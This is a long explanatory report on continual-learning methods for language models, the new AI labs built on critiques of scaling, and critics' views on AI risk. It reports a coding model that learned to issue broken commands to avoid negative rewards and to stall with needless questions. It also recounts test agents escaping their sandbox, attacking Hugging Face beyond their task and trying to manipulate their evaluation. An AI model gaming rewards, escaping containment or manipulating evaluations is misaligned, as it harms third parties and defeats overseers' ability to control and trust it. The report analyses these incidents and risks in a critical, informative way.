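Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones alongside them. The most popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves it unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

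This makes it cheap to give each customer a separate set of added weights, which the developer can remove if something goes wrong. Google already lets businesses adapt Gemini this way. According to Transformer, however, LoRA works for small updates but cannot handle larger changes in skill. It also reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because the added weights affect the model's answers on every subject.

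Sparse memory fine-tuning limits the changes more precisely. It uses a model with a built-in table of many memory slots, and each token activates only a few of them. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that this fact activates much more than ordinary text does. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, compared three ways of teaching a model new facts. The model learned the facts equally well each time, but its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary training on all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

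That is a large improvement, but the experiment concerned facts. A fact may fit into a few slots, whereas a skill such as editing in a client's style probably involves much more of the network. Developers also could not simply apply the method to any existing model, because the memory table has to be built in.

### Training on the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where the answers it trains on come from. In ordinary fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce answers from people or another model, while in on-policy training it learns from answers it generated itself. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that on-policy reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning, even when both taught the new task equally well.

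The researchers attribute this to how far training moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 89% of the time, correctly in its own words 10% of the time, and correctly in a textbook's words 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the textbook raises the share of answers in the textbook's words from 1% towards 100%. Reinforcement learning rewards both kinds of correct answer, so in the simplest case it keeps the ten-to-one ratio between them, and the model ends up answering in its own words 91% of the time and in the textbook's 9% of the time.

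Both methods produce a model that is always right, but fine-tuning changes the model more. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the change, is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, for fine-tuning and ln(1/0.11), or 2.2, for reinforcement learning. In the experiments, a larger divergence on the new task was associated with more forgetting.

Reinforcement learning is limited because it needs a reward and a model that already succeeds occasionally. Self-distillation does not require a reward. The developer gives one copy of the model, the teacher, an expert's example in its context. A second copy, the student, answers without the example, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The model thus learns to do tasks that previously required help from its context.

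Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that self-distillation taught new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting. One model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, the teacher is only as good as its in-context learning, so a model that cannot make use of an example in its prompt will gain little from self-distillation.

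### Training material that the model writes

In SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model might list facts that follow from it. The system trains a copy of the model on that list, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar lists.

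In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) report that SEAL raised accuracy on such questions from about 33% to 47%. It also helped a small model solve simplified ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But when the researchers updated the model repeatedly, it gradually forgot what it had learned from earlier passages. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it trains and tests a copy of the model to judge each piece of material.

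People often learn in a similar way, by rewriting lecture notes in their own words. But SEAL's only feedback comes from the developer's test questions, and an employee usually has nobody to write such questions about what last week's meeting implied.

### Updating weights while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use, normally by continuing to predict the next token. After each piece of text, the program applies the same rule as in ordinary training:

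W_new = W_old − step size × gradient of the loss on the latest input

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it from the weights lowers the loss. Suppose a model reads a letter that mentions a town called Ostrel Bay three times. In this simplified example, a single weight, w, sets the probability p that "Bay" follows "Ostrel", with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is −ln p, its gradient is −(1 − p), and the step size is 2.

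| Mention of the town | Weight before | Probability of "Bay" | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.00 | 12% | −0.88 | −0.24 |
| Second | −0.24 | 44% | −0.56 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.88 | 71% | −0.29 | 1.47 |

By the end of the letter, the model would give "Bay" a probability of 81%. The largest change came after the first mention, when the prediction was worst. Sutton calls this "surprise" and says language models lack it after release.

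If the next letter is about Ostrel Castle, the new weight will make the model's first prediction worse than if it had never read about the bay. Systems commonly avoid this by restoring the old weights after each document, but this also erases what the model learned from it. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that test-time training contributes to continual learning only when the useful changes carry over to later work.

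So far, researchers have used the method mainly to process long texts with less computation. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a model with 3 billion parameters. As the text grew longer, the model's predictions improved as much as those of a standard transformer, and with 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. The standard transformer was much better at finding a particular detail in the text, because it has access to every token, while the other model's weights store only a compressed version.

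### Layers that change at different speeds

In Google's Titans design, the main part of the model stays frozen during use, while a small memory module updates its weights whenever it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this idea with layers that update at a range of speeds. The fast layers change immediately, while the slow ones stay stable so that new information does not overwrite what they store.

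Google built a model called Hope to test the idea, and it did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, told an investor that he doubted the method was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

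Liu's main objection applies to most of these methods because people still prepare the data and decide which parts of the model to update and when. He thinks a system that learned as people do would collect its own data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

### Comparing the methods

To meet Patel's demand, a method would have to produce lasting knowledge, preserve old abilities, improve skill as well as recall, and be cheap enough to run for each user. The table gives a rough judgement of each method, with costs mostly inferred from how the methods work.

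| Method | Does the knowledge last? | Do old abilities survive? | Does skill improve? | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and saved history | While the text is kept | Yes, though wrong notes mislead | Somewhat | More text to process on each task |
| LoRA | Yes | Partly | Yes, for small changes | A short training run and a small file |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Yes | Mostly | Unclear, tested on facts | A short training run and a few changed slots |
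| On-policy reinforcement learning and self-distillation | Yes | Mostly | Yes | High, unless users share a model |
| SEAL | Until later updates erase it | Partly | Some evidence | Very high |
| Test-time training | Usually until the document ends | Yes, if the weights are restored | Little evidence | Temporary weights for each session |
| Nested Learning | That is the aim | Better than in a standard transformer | Untested in realistic work | Unknown for large models |
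| Continual backpropagation | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, in small networks | High, unless users share a model |

Storing a separate copy of a whole model for each user would be very expensive. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so copies for a million users would take up 140 million gigabytes. Separate LoRA weights at 0.4% of that size would take up 560,000 gigabytes. Developers could also combine methods, for example by using self-distillation to train a small set of LoRA weights for each customer.

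Researchers have tested notes and long histories on the strongest models and on realistic work, but most of the evidence for changing weights comes from smaller models and narrower tests. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, though they have invited other researchers to add some. Their benchmark therefore doesn't yet show whether such a method would beat the 25% gain from a plain history.

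### What products do in December 2026

Most products still do not update the model's weights. Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex follow set procedures for saving memories and reusable skills, according to *Continual Learning Exam*, though the agent can choose what to save. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the company is developing a separate model that continuously learns how an organisation works and rewrites employees' prompts before they reach a model such as Claude or GPT. The company's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks the lack of continual learning comes mainly from how companies design and deploy AI systems, and is not necessarily a fundamental limit of the models.

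Composer, a programming model in the code editor Cursor, is an exception. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on real users' sessions and can produce a new version every five hours. The company says it uses real sessions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and come from the company's own tests.

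Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient. Cursor reduces forgetting by combining data from many users in each update, which a person with a single stream of experience cannot do. Javed would rather teach his own copy of the model, because a user who wants to teach the shared one a personal preference has to compete with what everyone else is teaching it.

Other companies offer a version of this to businesses. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own software, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses the service to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. This tailors the training more closely to one workplace, but a model still needs accumulated feedback, while an employee can learn from a single correction.

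### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

A safety test examines a model with one particular set of weights, so the result may no longer apply if the weights change. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that for a model that keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

Frequent updates leave little time for testing. If a thorough outside evaluation took two weeks, a model updated every five hours would change about 67 times before the results arrived. If every user had a separate set of weights, nobody could evaluate each one by hand.

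Forgetting can also make a model less safe. A model learns through training to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can weaken that behaviour like any other. Transformer warns that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its initial training, and that malicious users could teach it to be racist.

Training on real use can also introduce new faults. According to daily.dev, Composer learned to issue broken commands because this let it avoid negative rewards. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These faults are minor in a programming tool, but testing the model before that training could not have revealed them.

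Developers could run automatic tests on every new version, limit how much each update changes the weights, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. These measures would catch sudden, familiar problems more easily than a slow change that no test was designed to detect. Liu adds that when several parts of a model learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

Sutton thinks developers now keep a language model's knowledge correct by freezing its weights, since people check the knowledge during training and nothing changes it later. He wants an agent that can keep its own knowledge coherent as it learns, and calls this Oak Lab's biggest ambition. Until someone builds such an agent, saved notes have a safety advantage. They can also mislead a model, but a person can read and delete a bad note, and the weights remain the ones the developer tested.

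## The companies founded on these critiques

Most of the leading critics now run companies trying to build the alternatives they describe. Investors call such companies neolabs, meaning start-ups that put long-term research ahead of products. The table covers six neolabs whose founders want to change how AI systems learn or what they learn from. Much of the work in the last column predates the company or comes from outside it, so it is better evidence of what the founders believe than of what their companies have achieved.

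| Company | Founders | Technical bet | Reported funding | Related public work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | An undisclosed method, meant to generalize better | About $3 billion, then perhaps $5 billion from Nvidia | None from the company |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and colleagues | World models that predict embeddings | About $1 billion | JEPA papers such as *LeWorldModel* |
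| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li and three colleagues | Models that generate three-dimensional spaces | About $1.2 billion | Marble, a product that creates 3D scenes |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | About $1.1 billion | AlphaGo and AlphaProof, at Google DeepMind |
| Oak Lab | Richard Sutton, Khurram Javed | Agents that never stop learning and form their own concepts | – | The Alberta Plan and continual backpropagation |
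| Ndea | François Chollet, Mike Knoop | Neural networks that guide a search for programs | – | The ARC tests, from a separate nonprofit |

### How the technical bets differ

AMI Labs is developing the kind of world model that LeCun designed at Meta. LeCun is its chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the medical software company Nabla, runs it. Ámbito's *Neolabs* dates AMI's funding round to March 2026 and describes the company as more concerned with new architectures than with an immediate product.

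Palazzolo and Hornstein, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*, mention AMI Labs and World Labs together, but the two companies take nearly opposite approaches. World Labs' Marble generates a detailed scene that a user can move through, whereas LeCun thinks generating so much detail wastes computing power. World Labs could also prosper whether or not its model brings machines closer to general intelligence, because a game designer may pay for a good 3D scene either way.

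Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab both want agents to learn from their own experience, but Sutton now has more doubts about current deep learning methods than he expressed in his essay with Silver. If Ineffable Intelligence succeeded with ordinary deep networks and a lot of practice, that would support the essay over Sutton's later opinion.

Chollet and Knoop started Ndea to develop the method Chollet has long favoured, which searches for a short program that explains a few examples. If the program has four steps and there are 100 possible operations for each, there are 100^4, or 100 million, candidates. If a neural network can use the examples to narrow each step to five likely operations, only 625 candidates remain, and a computer can try them all. But the network then has to make good predictions on unfamiliar problems, so some of the difficulty of generalization shifts to the network.

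Flapping Airplanes, another American laboratory, is looking for ways to train and run models with less data and computing power. According to Ámbito, it raised $180 million in January 2026 and later $1 billion in a round led by Index Ventures and Lux Capital. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company, probably this one, with no product and a valuation of $6 billion.

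### Safe Superintelligence before and after Nvidia

Safe Superintelligence announced itself in 2024 as a company with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founders promised that short-term products would not distract it. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) records that the company raised $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and NFDG, the fund Gross ran with a partner. It raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

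Gross left in June 2025 and joined Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. He acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI, but told his staff and investors that "we have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do".

A year later, SSI turned to Nvidia for much more computing power for the research that Sutskever considers worth scaling up. In a joint statement on 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia called Nvidia's investment "substantial" without giving an amount. SSI will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, and they will also work together on Nvidia's present and future computing platforms.

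SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the deal is worth multiple billions of dollars. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. Globes also reports about $5 billion from Nvidia but gives a total of $7 billion, perhaps because it leaves out the first $1 billion.

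SiliconANGLE also says that Nvidia credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but the joint statement describes "a new research direction" without mentioning any result.

SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The article quotes Sutskever as saying the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". This is a little more specific than what he told Patel, and it fits his interest in emotions as a value function. But many research programmes could be described as inspired by the brain in this way, including Google's work on layers that learn at different speeds.

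### The unconfirmed model of August 2026

Reports that SSI was about to release its first model came partly from people with a financial interest in the company. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, traces them to three people. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year, but did not name the model. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Gavin Baker, the founder of Atreides Management, had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release a model in August. Andreessen Horowitz and Atreides have both invested in SSI.

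The weight updates that Globes reported would be a form of test-time training. The newspaper also quoted an unnamed University of Toronto researcher who claimed to have used a secretive company's model that knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years. A system could give the same impression by searching an archive of the researcher's writing, without changing any weights.

Even if the rumour was true, the model may not have been meant to compete with the strongest products. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that he expected a lean model that would improve as it learned about each user.

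Baker's date passed without a confirmed release. In late September, Minval Politika's summary of a *Financial Times* article described SSI as having no revenue and not yet seeking any. In October, Singh described the company's goal and funding but mentioned no model. SSI had still not confirmed a release by December 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch had estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything that year, and a 42% chance that it would still have made nothing public by the end of 2028.

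### How much money the new laboratories have raised

Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had released anything commercial. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

Other counts are much larger. Radical Ventures, which published *The Rise of the NeoLab*, is a venture firm that has invested in World Labs. Leonis Capital is also a venture firm.

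| Count | Laboratories | Money raised | Period | Average per laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | Two years | $793 million |
| Radical Ventures | More than 40 | $40 billion | Three years | Up to $1 billion |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | Since 2024 | $792 million |

The totals differ fourfold, but the averages per company are close, so most of the difference comes from which companies are included. None of these totals measures how much has been invested in alternatives to scaling language models. Thinking Machines, for example, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, and its product, Tinker, helps customers fine-tune language models. Many of the other companies work on robots or scientific research and need not take a position on scaling.

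### What an investment is evidence of

Investors could accept SSI's $32 billion valuation and still think that Sutskever was much more likely to fail than to succeed. The Financial Times article mentions a possible valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. Suppose SSI would be worth that much if its method worked and nothing if it failed. A 1.6% chance of success would then justify its valuation, since 0.016 × $2 trillion is $32 billion. Investors would want better odds to make up for years of waiting and for the new shares that SSI would sell along the way, but an expected return of five times their money would require only an 8% chance.

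The price may also reflect the researchers more than the idea. Leonis Capital compares the funding of neolabs to an auction of researchers who have left large companies. Because these laboratories have little revenue or published research, investors look at who founded them, who has agreed to join and who else is investing. Strong demand in one round can then help justify a higher price in the next.

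If Rojas is describing Flapping Airplanes, the company's valuation comes to about $250 million for each of its roughly 24 employees. According to Low (2026), the heads of the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire an AI expert. Few employees of any laboratory could attract such an offer, but a buyer who wanted the whole team might pay billions even if its research had produced nothing.

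Leonis Capital also compares neolabs to biotechnology companies, which need years of funding before anyone knows whether a drug works. A drug has to pass several stages of clinical trials, so investors can revalue the company as evidence arrives. Neolabs have no agreed equivalent to these trials, though outside tests of how much practice their systems need to learn a task could serve as one.

Nvidia had better information than most investors because it saw SSI's research, but it also had another reason to invest. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors. If Nvidia invests $5 billion and SSI spends $4 billion of it on systems that cost Nvidia $1 billion to make, Nvidia has spent a net $2 billion for shares with a nominal value of $5 billion. It has also won a customer from Google, a rival supplier of AI chips. An ordinary investor with the same opinion of the research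 might have paid much less.

Some investors think most of these companies will fail. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital, whom Low quotes, expects that the "vast majority" will not cross the technical gap and will end up with something slightly better than existing products, which he says will not matter. But Garg is judging them as businesses. A method that improved learning a little could be scientifically important even if its inventor could not build a business on it.

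### Financial interests on both sides

The founders have a commercial interest in arguing that scaling language models will not produce general intelligence. An investor who thought that OpenAI or Anthropic would soon reach it by present methods would have little reason to fund a small laboratory trying a different method. LeCun, for example, calls language models useless for industrial sensor data, and AMI Labs hopes to serve customers who work with that data.

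Most of the founders held their views before they started their companies. Chollet published his measure of intelligence in 2019, LeCun proposed his six-part agent in 2022 while working at Meta, and Sutton has worked on learning from experience for decades. Sutskever's case is less clear, because he was more enthusiastic about scaling when he was at OpenAI and turned to research after founding SSI. A change in the evidence could explain that timing just as well as his interests could.

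Chollet and Knoop have a more unusual conflict of interest, because their nonprofit, ARC Prize, runs the tests that measure the ability Ndea hopes to build. Low scores for language models make Ndea's approach look more necessary. ARC Prize openly reported GPT-6 Astra's high scores, which is some reassurance that the conflict doesn't distort the results it publishes. It is harder for outsiders to check whether the conflict influences what the next test measures.

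Companies that sell scaled models have at least as much at stake. The Financial Times article says Anthropic and OpenAI may sell shares to the public at valuations many times their revenue, and buyers would need to believe that the models will keep improving. OpenAI chose the measure, the code sample and the models behind its November figures on perplexity. Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. These choices could favour each company's own method even if neither company distorted anything.

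Employees' decisions are also weak evidence of who is right. Gross left SSI for Meta, and Low reports that two founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. They may have lost faith in the research or simply received very good offers.

### Large computers and the same research elsewhere

Like SSI, Flapping Airplanes needs a great deal of money for research. It has raised $1 billion, although it wants to build models that need less computing power. Searching for an efficient method can itself be expensive. Testing 50 ideas, each with a hundredth of the computing power of a full-sized run, takes half as much computing power as the full-sized run, and the best idea must then be tested at a larger scale.

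Large companies are also paying for much of the same research. Google developed Nested Learning for continual learning and Genie 3 for generating worlds, and Silver worked on AlphaProof there. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 before LeCun left. Large companies own parts of the new companies too. Exame (2026) notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in SSI, which gives SSI the backing of two rival chip makers. Alphabet's venture fund GV and Nvidia have both invested in Flapping Airplanes.

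These investments are cheap insurance for Alphabet. It can keep scaling Gemini and still benefit if someone else finds a better learning method. If that method is published, Alphabet could also use it in its own models, with more computing power than the inventor has. The companies the critics founded might therefore lose even if the critics are right about scaling.

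## What the critics think of the risks of AI

People who doubt that scaling will produce general intelligence disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sutskever wants limits on the most powerful future systems. LeCun is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, and Sutton encourages people to welcome intelligent machines as their successors. Marcus wants companies to take today's AI agents off the market.

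### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a swarm of agents through a cybersecurity test. The agents found ways to communicate outside their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to BusinessToday's *AI safety warning*, the attack was not part of their assigned task, and they also tried to manipulate the evaluation. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control on other occasions. Independent researchers said the company knew about some of these incidents and did not disclose them.

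Dario Amodei responded in September with a call to "pace the frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026) reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to admit outside evaluators.

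As Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a system's goals match what people want). The same day, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people.

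### Sutskever's worry about power

Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that "the whole problem is the power." He thinks even most AI researchers cannot imagine how powerful future systems will be, much as a young person can discuss old age without knowing how frailty feels. He has therefore come to favour releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does.

This fits poorly with SSI's original plan to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products first. Sutskever told Patel that the plan would protect the company from commercial pressure, but that he might change it. He also said that even a superintelligence would need to be released gradually. Patel argued for gradual release by citing aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

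Sutskever also predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, fierce competitors would work together on safety, governments would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI a year later fit this prediction well. But the systems that alarmed those companies were built with the training methods he considers incomplete.

He thinks companies should aim to build an AI that cares about sentient life. He expects this to be easier than building one that cares only about people, because the AI itself will be sentient. He cites human empathy for animals as a partial precedent, and thinks it arises because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. The argument is speculative, since nobody knows whether such an AI would be sentient or would model others this way.

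Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If there were 8 trillion AIs and 8 billion people, only 0.1% of sentient beings would be human, and an AI that cared equally about all sentient beings might give human interests little weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one. He said capping the power of the strongest system would help, but he did not know how to do it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI proposal that would require safeguards before each increase.

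Sutskever thinks a cap on the power of AI systems matters because even a sensible goal could have bad results if a very powerful system pursued it single-mindedly. He suggests that developers might avoid building a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense. He notes that people tire of one reward and move on to another.

Sutskever's main criticism of language models is that they generalize unreliably, and he suggests that when an AI learns human values imperfectly or pursues them badly, this may be another example of the same problem. If he is right, a method that generalized better could make AI safer as well as more capable. However, better generalization would not be enough, because it would also help a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal in new situations.

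Sutskever signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, and commented that efforts to control the pace of development must be international and could make things worse if implemented badly. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories ask governments to prepare ways to slow development but do not ask for a slowdown now. So Sutskever's signature does not show that he wants one yet.

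### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it is now:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that can settle how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
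4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton accepts that creating intelligent machines could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. He says people can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas they will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. He considers this one of the great stages of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the origin of life. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

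Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and the last can be challenged. Countries that disagree about how the world should be run can still agree to restrict a particular technology, especially if only a few companies can build it. The most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. Sutton could reply that rivalry makes such agreements fragile, and that a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage over people than one person has over another. These are reasons to think succession is likely, but they do not show that it is inevitable.

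Even if succession were certain, people could have good reason to oppose some forms of it. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that being related to them would not make anyone comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change he was agreeing to.

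Patel proposed treating AI as parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and willing to refuse harmful requests, but not planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. He warned people against feeling entitled to control the future, because groups with different plans for it would come into conflict. But he agreed that it is important for change to be voluntary.

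That last point is hard to reconcile with welcoming succession. A company that builds a successor to humanity imposes its plan for the future on everyone else, and most people have not consented. Sutton might answer that nobody can prevent succession. But if change should be voluntary, people who object have a strong claim to try to delay or shape it.

### LeCun's objectives and guardrails

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked and that the sandboxes (isolated computer environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks better engineering would have prevented the attacks.

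He also called Amodei "completely deluded" and said that warnings about extinction frighten the public and harm the industry. He blamed much of the alarm on effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many members who worry about AI risk. These remarks concern the motives behind the warnings and the effects of the warnings, so they do little to show that the warnings are wrong.

LeCun gave a more substantive reason in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article he wrote with Anthony Zador. They argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligent machines need not have it. The usual reply is that a machine could seek resources or resist interference simply because doing so helps with whatever task it has.

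LeCun's proposal for making powerful AI safe, which he called objective-driven AI in his 2024 lecture, adds guardrails to the costs that his planning agent tries to minimise:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. The guardrail cost rises if the plan would break a safety rule, such as one against hurting people. Designers would build in the guardrails, and the agent could not change them by learning.

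LeCun's design has an advantage over current language models, whose trained refusals can be bypassed with a cleverly worded prompt. A user could set a new task, but the agent would still have to check every plan against the same guardrails.

However, the agent can check only the results that it predicts. Suppose a domestic robot has to fetch a glass and compares three plans:

| Plan | Task cost | True guardrail cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Total the robot compares |
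|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past a person | 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Wait for the person to move | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Step on a blanket with a child under it | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The robot chooses the third plan because its world model has missed the child. Searching through more plans can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 plans that *LeWorldModel*'s planner can compare were dangerous. If the system misjudged one in a thousand of these, three dangerous plans would look safe. The system would choose one of the three if it rated that plan better for the task than every safe plan.

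LeCun could reply that designers can add a penalty for uncertainty, so that the robot avoids stepping where it cannot see. They could also test and improve the guardrails, as engineers do with other machines. This answer is reasonable for a domestic robot, but less reassuring for a system that can find plans its designers would never think to test.

The guardrails also rely on the world model's embeddings, so they cannot penalise a danger that an embedding leaves out. Designers could train a separate network to recognise harm from examples, but that network might fail in unfamiliar situations, which is the weakness LeCun finds in language models.

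LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack raises a further problem for his proposal. If the agents did only what their developers had asked, an AI can cause harm without any urge to dominate. The developers failed to anticipate what their instructions and restrictions would allow, and designers of guardrails could make the same mistake. If BusinessToday is right that the attack was not part of the assigned task, LeCun's word "exactly" is too strong, although the agents may still have been pursuing the goal of the test.

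### Marcus, Chollet and Patel

Marcus thinks today's agents are dangerous because they are unreliable. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, published in September, Marcus (2026) pointed to an Axios report of far more incidents than the dozens OpenAI had disclosed. He acknowledged that most were not known to have caused real-world harm, but he thought they might have been illegal and complained that the American government had neither investigated them nor ordered a recall.

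After another incident at Anthropic, Marcus himself demanded a recall. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he compared the agents to cars with defective brakes and wrote that companies should withdraw them until they can be fixed. His comparison does not depend on any forecast about general intelligence. However, a recall would also remove many useful products, and a count of incidents that does not measure their severity is weak support for such a broad step.

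In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that an AI that improved itself would run into bottlenecks, as science does. Scientists keep improving their tools and methods, but in his view progress remains roughly steady even as resources grow. His argument casts doubt on one route to disaster, sudden runaway self-improvement, but does not address the harm that people might do with powerful AI or that an unreliable agent might cause by accident.

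Patel criticizes current AI systems, but he takes the dangers of future ones seriously. He told Sutton that people have reason to worry when entities they do not fully understand gain so much power so quickly. He now expects AI to match the best human experts by 2030, so he cannot treat this as a distant problem.

### Whether a limited system can be dangerous

The incidents show that AI can be dangerous even if general intelligence is far away. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that many critics consider far from generally intelligent. They needed only skill at computer security, access to a network and a goal that the attack appeared to serve. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but still counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their sandboxes.

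Rare failures also add up when companies run agents on a large scale. If agents did something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and a company ran 10 million tasks a day, its agents would take 100 harmful actions a day. Better agents might fail less often, but customers would probably trust them with more important work, so each failure could do more damage.

The July attack does not show that current agents could cause human extinction. Breaking into a company's computers is a serious offence, but it falls far short of gaining lasting control over people. The attack is also only partial evidence for Amodei's forecast about the internet, which concerns what agents may soon be able to do. Even if LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, he could still be wrong to have no concerns about it, because companies may keep building bad sandboxes.

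How long general intelligence takes to arrive is a separate question from how dangerous it would be. Sutskever thinks it could take up to 20 years but expects it to be enormously powerful. A long wait would help only if people used the time to prepare.

### Systems that learn after release

The critics' proposed alternatives could bring their own risks. If Sutskever's ideal system learned its job after release, tests before release would miss most of its skills. What it learned would depend on its employers and on events its developer could not foresee.

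Patel called the prospect "very precarious", partly because copies of an AI system could pool what they learned. Sutton warned Patel that knowledge from another copy might contain viruses or "hidden goals", and that a system that absorbed it could lose its mind. Sutton expects protecting against this to become a major problem.

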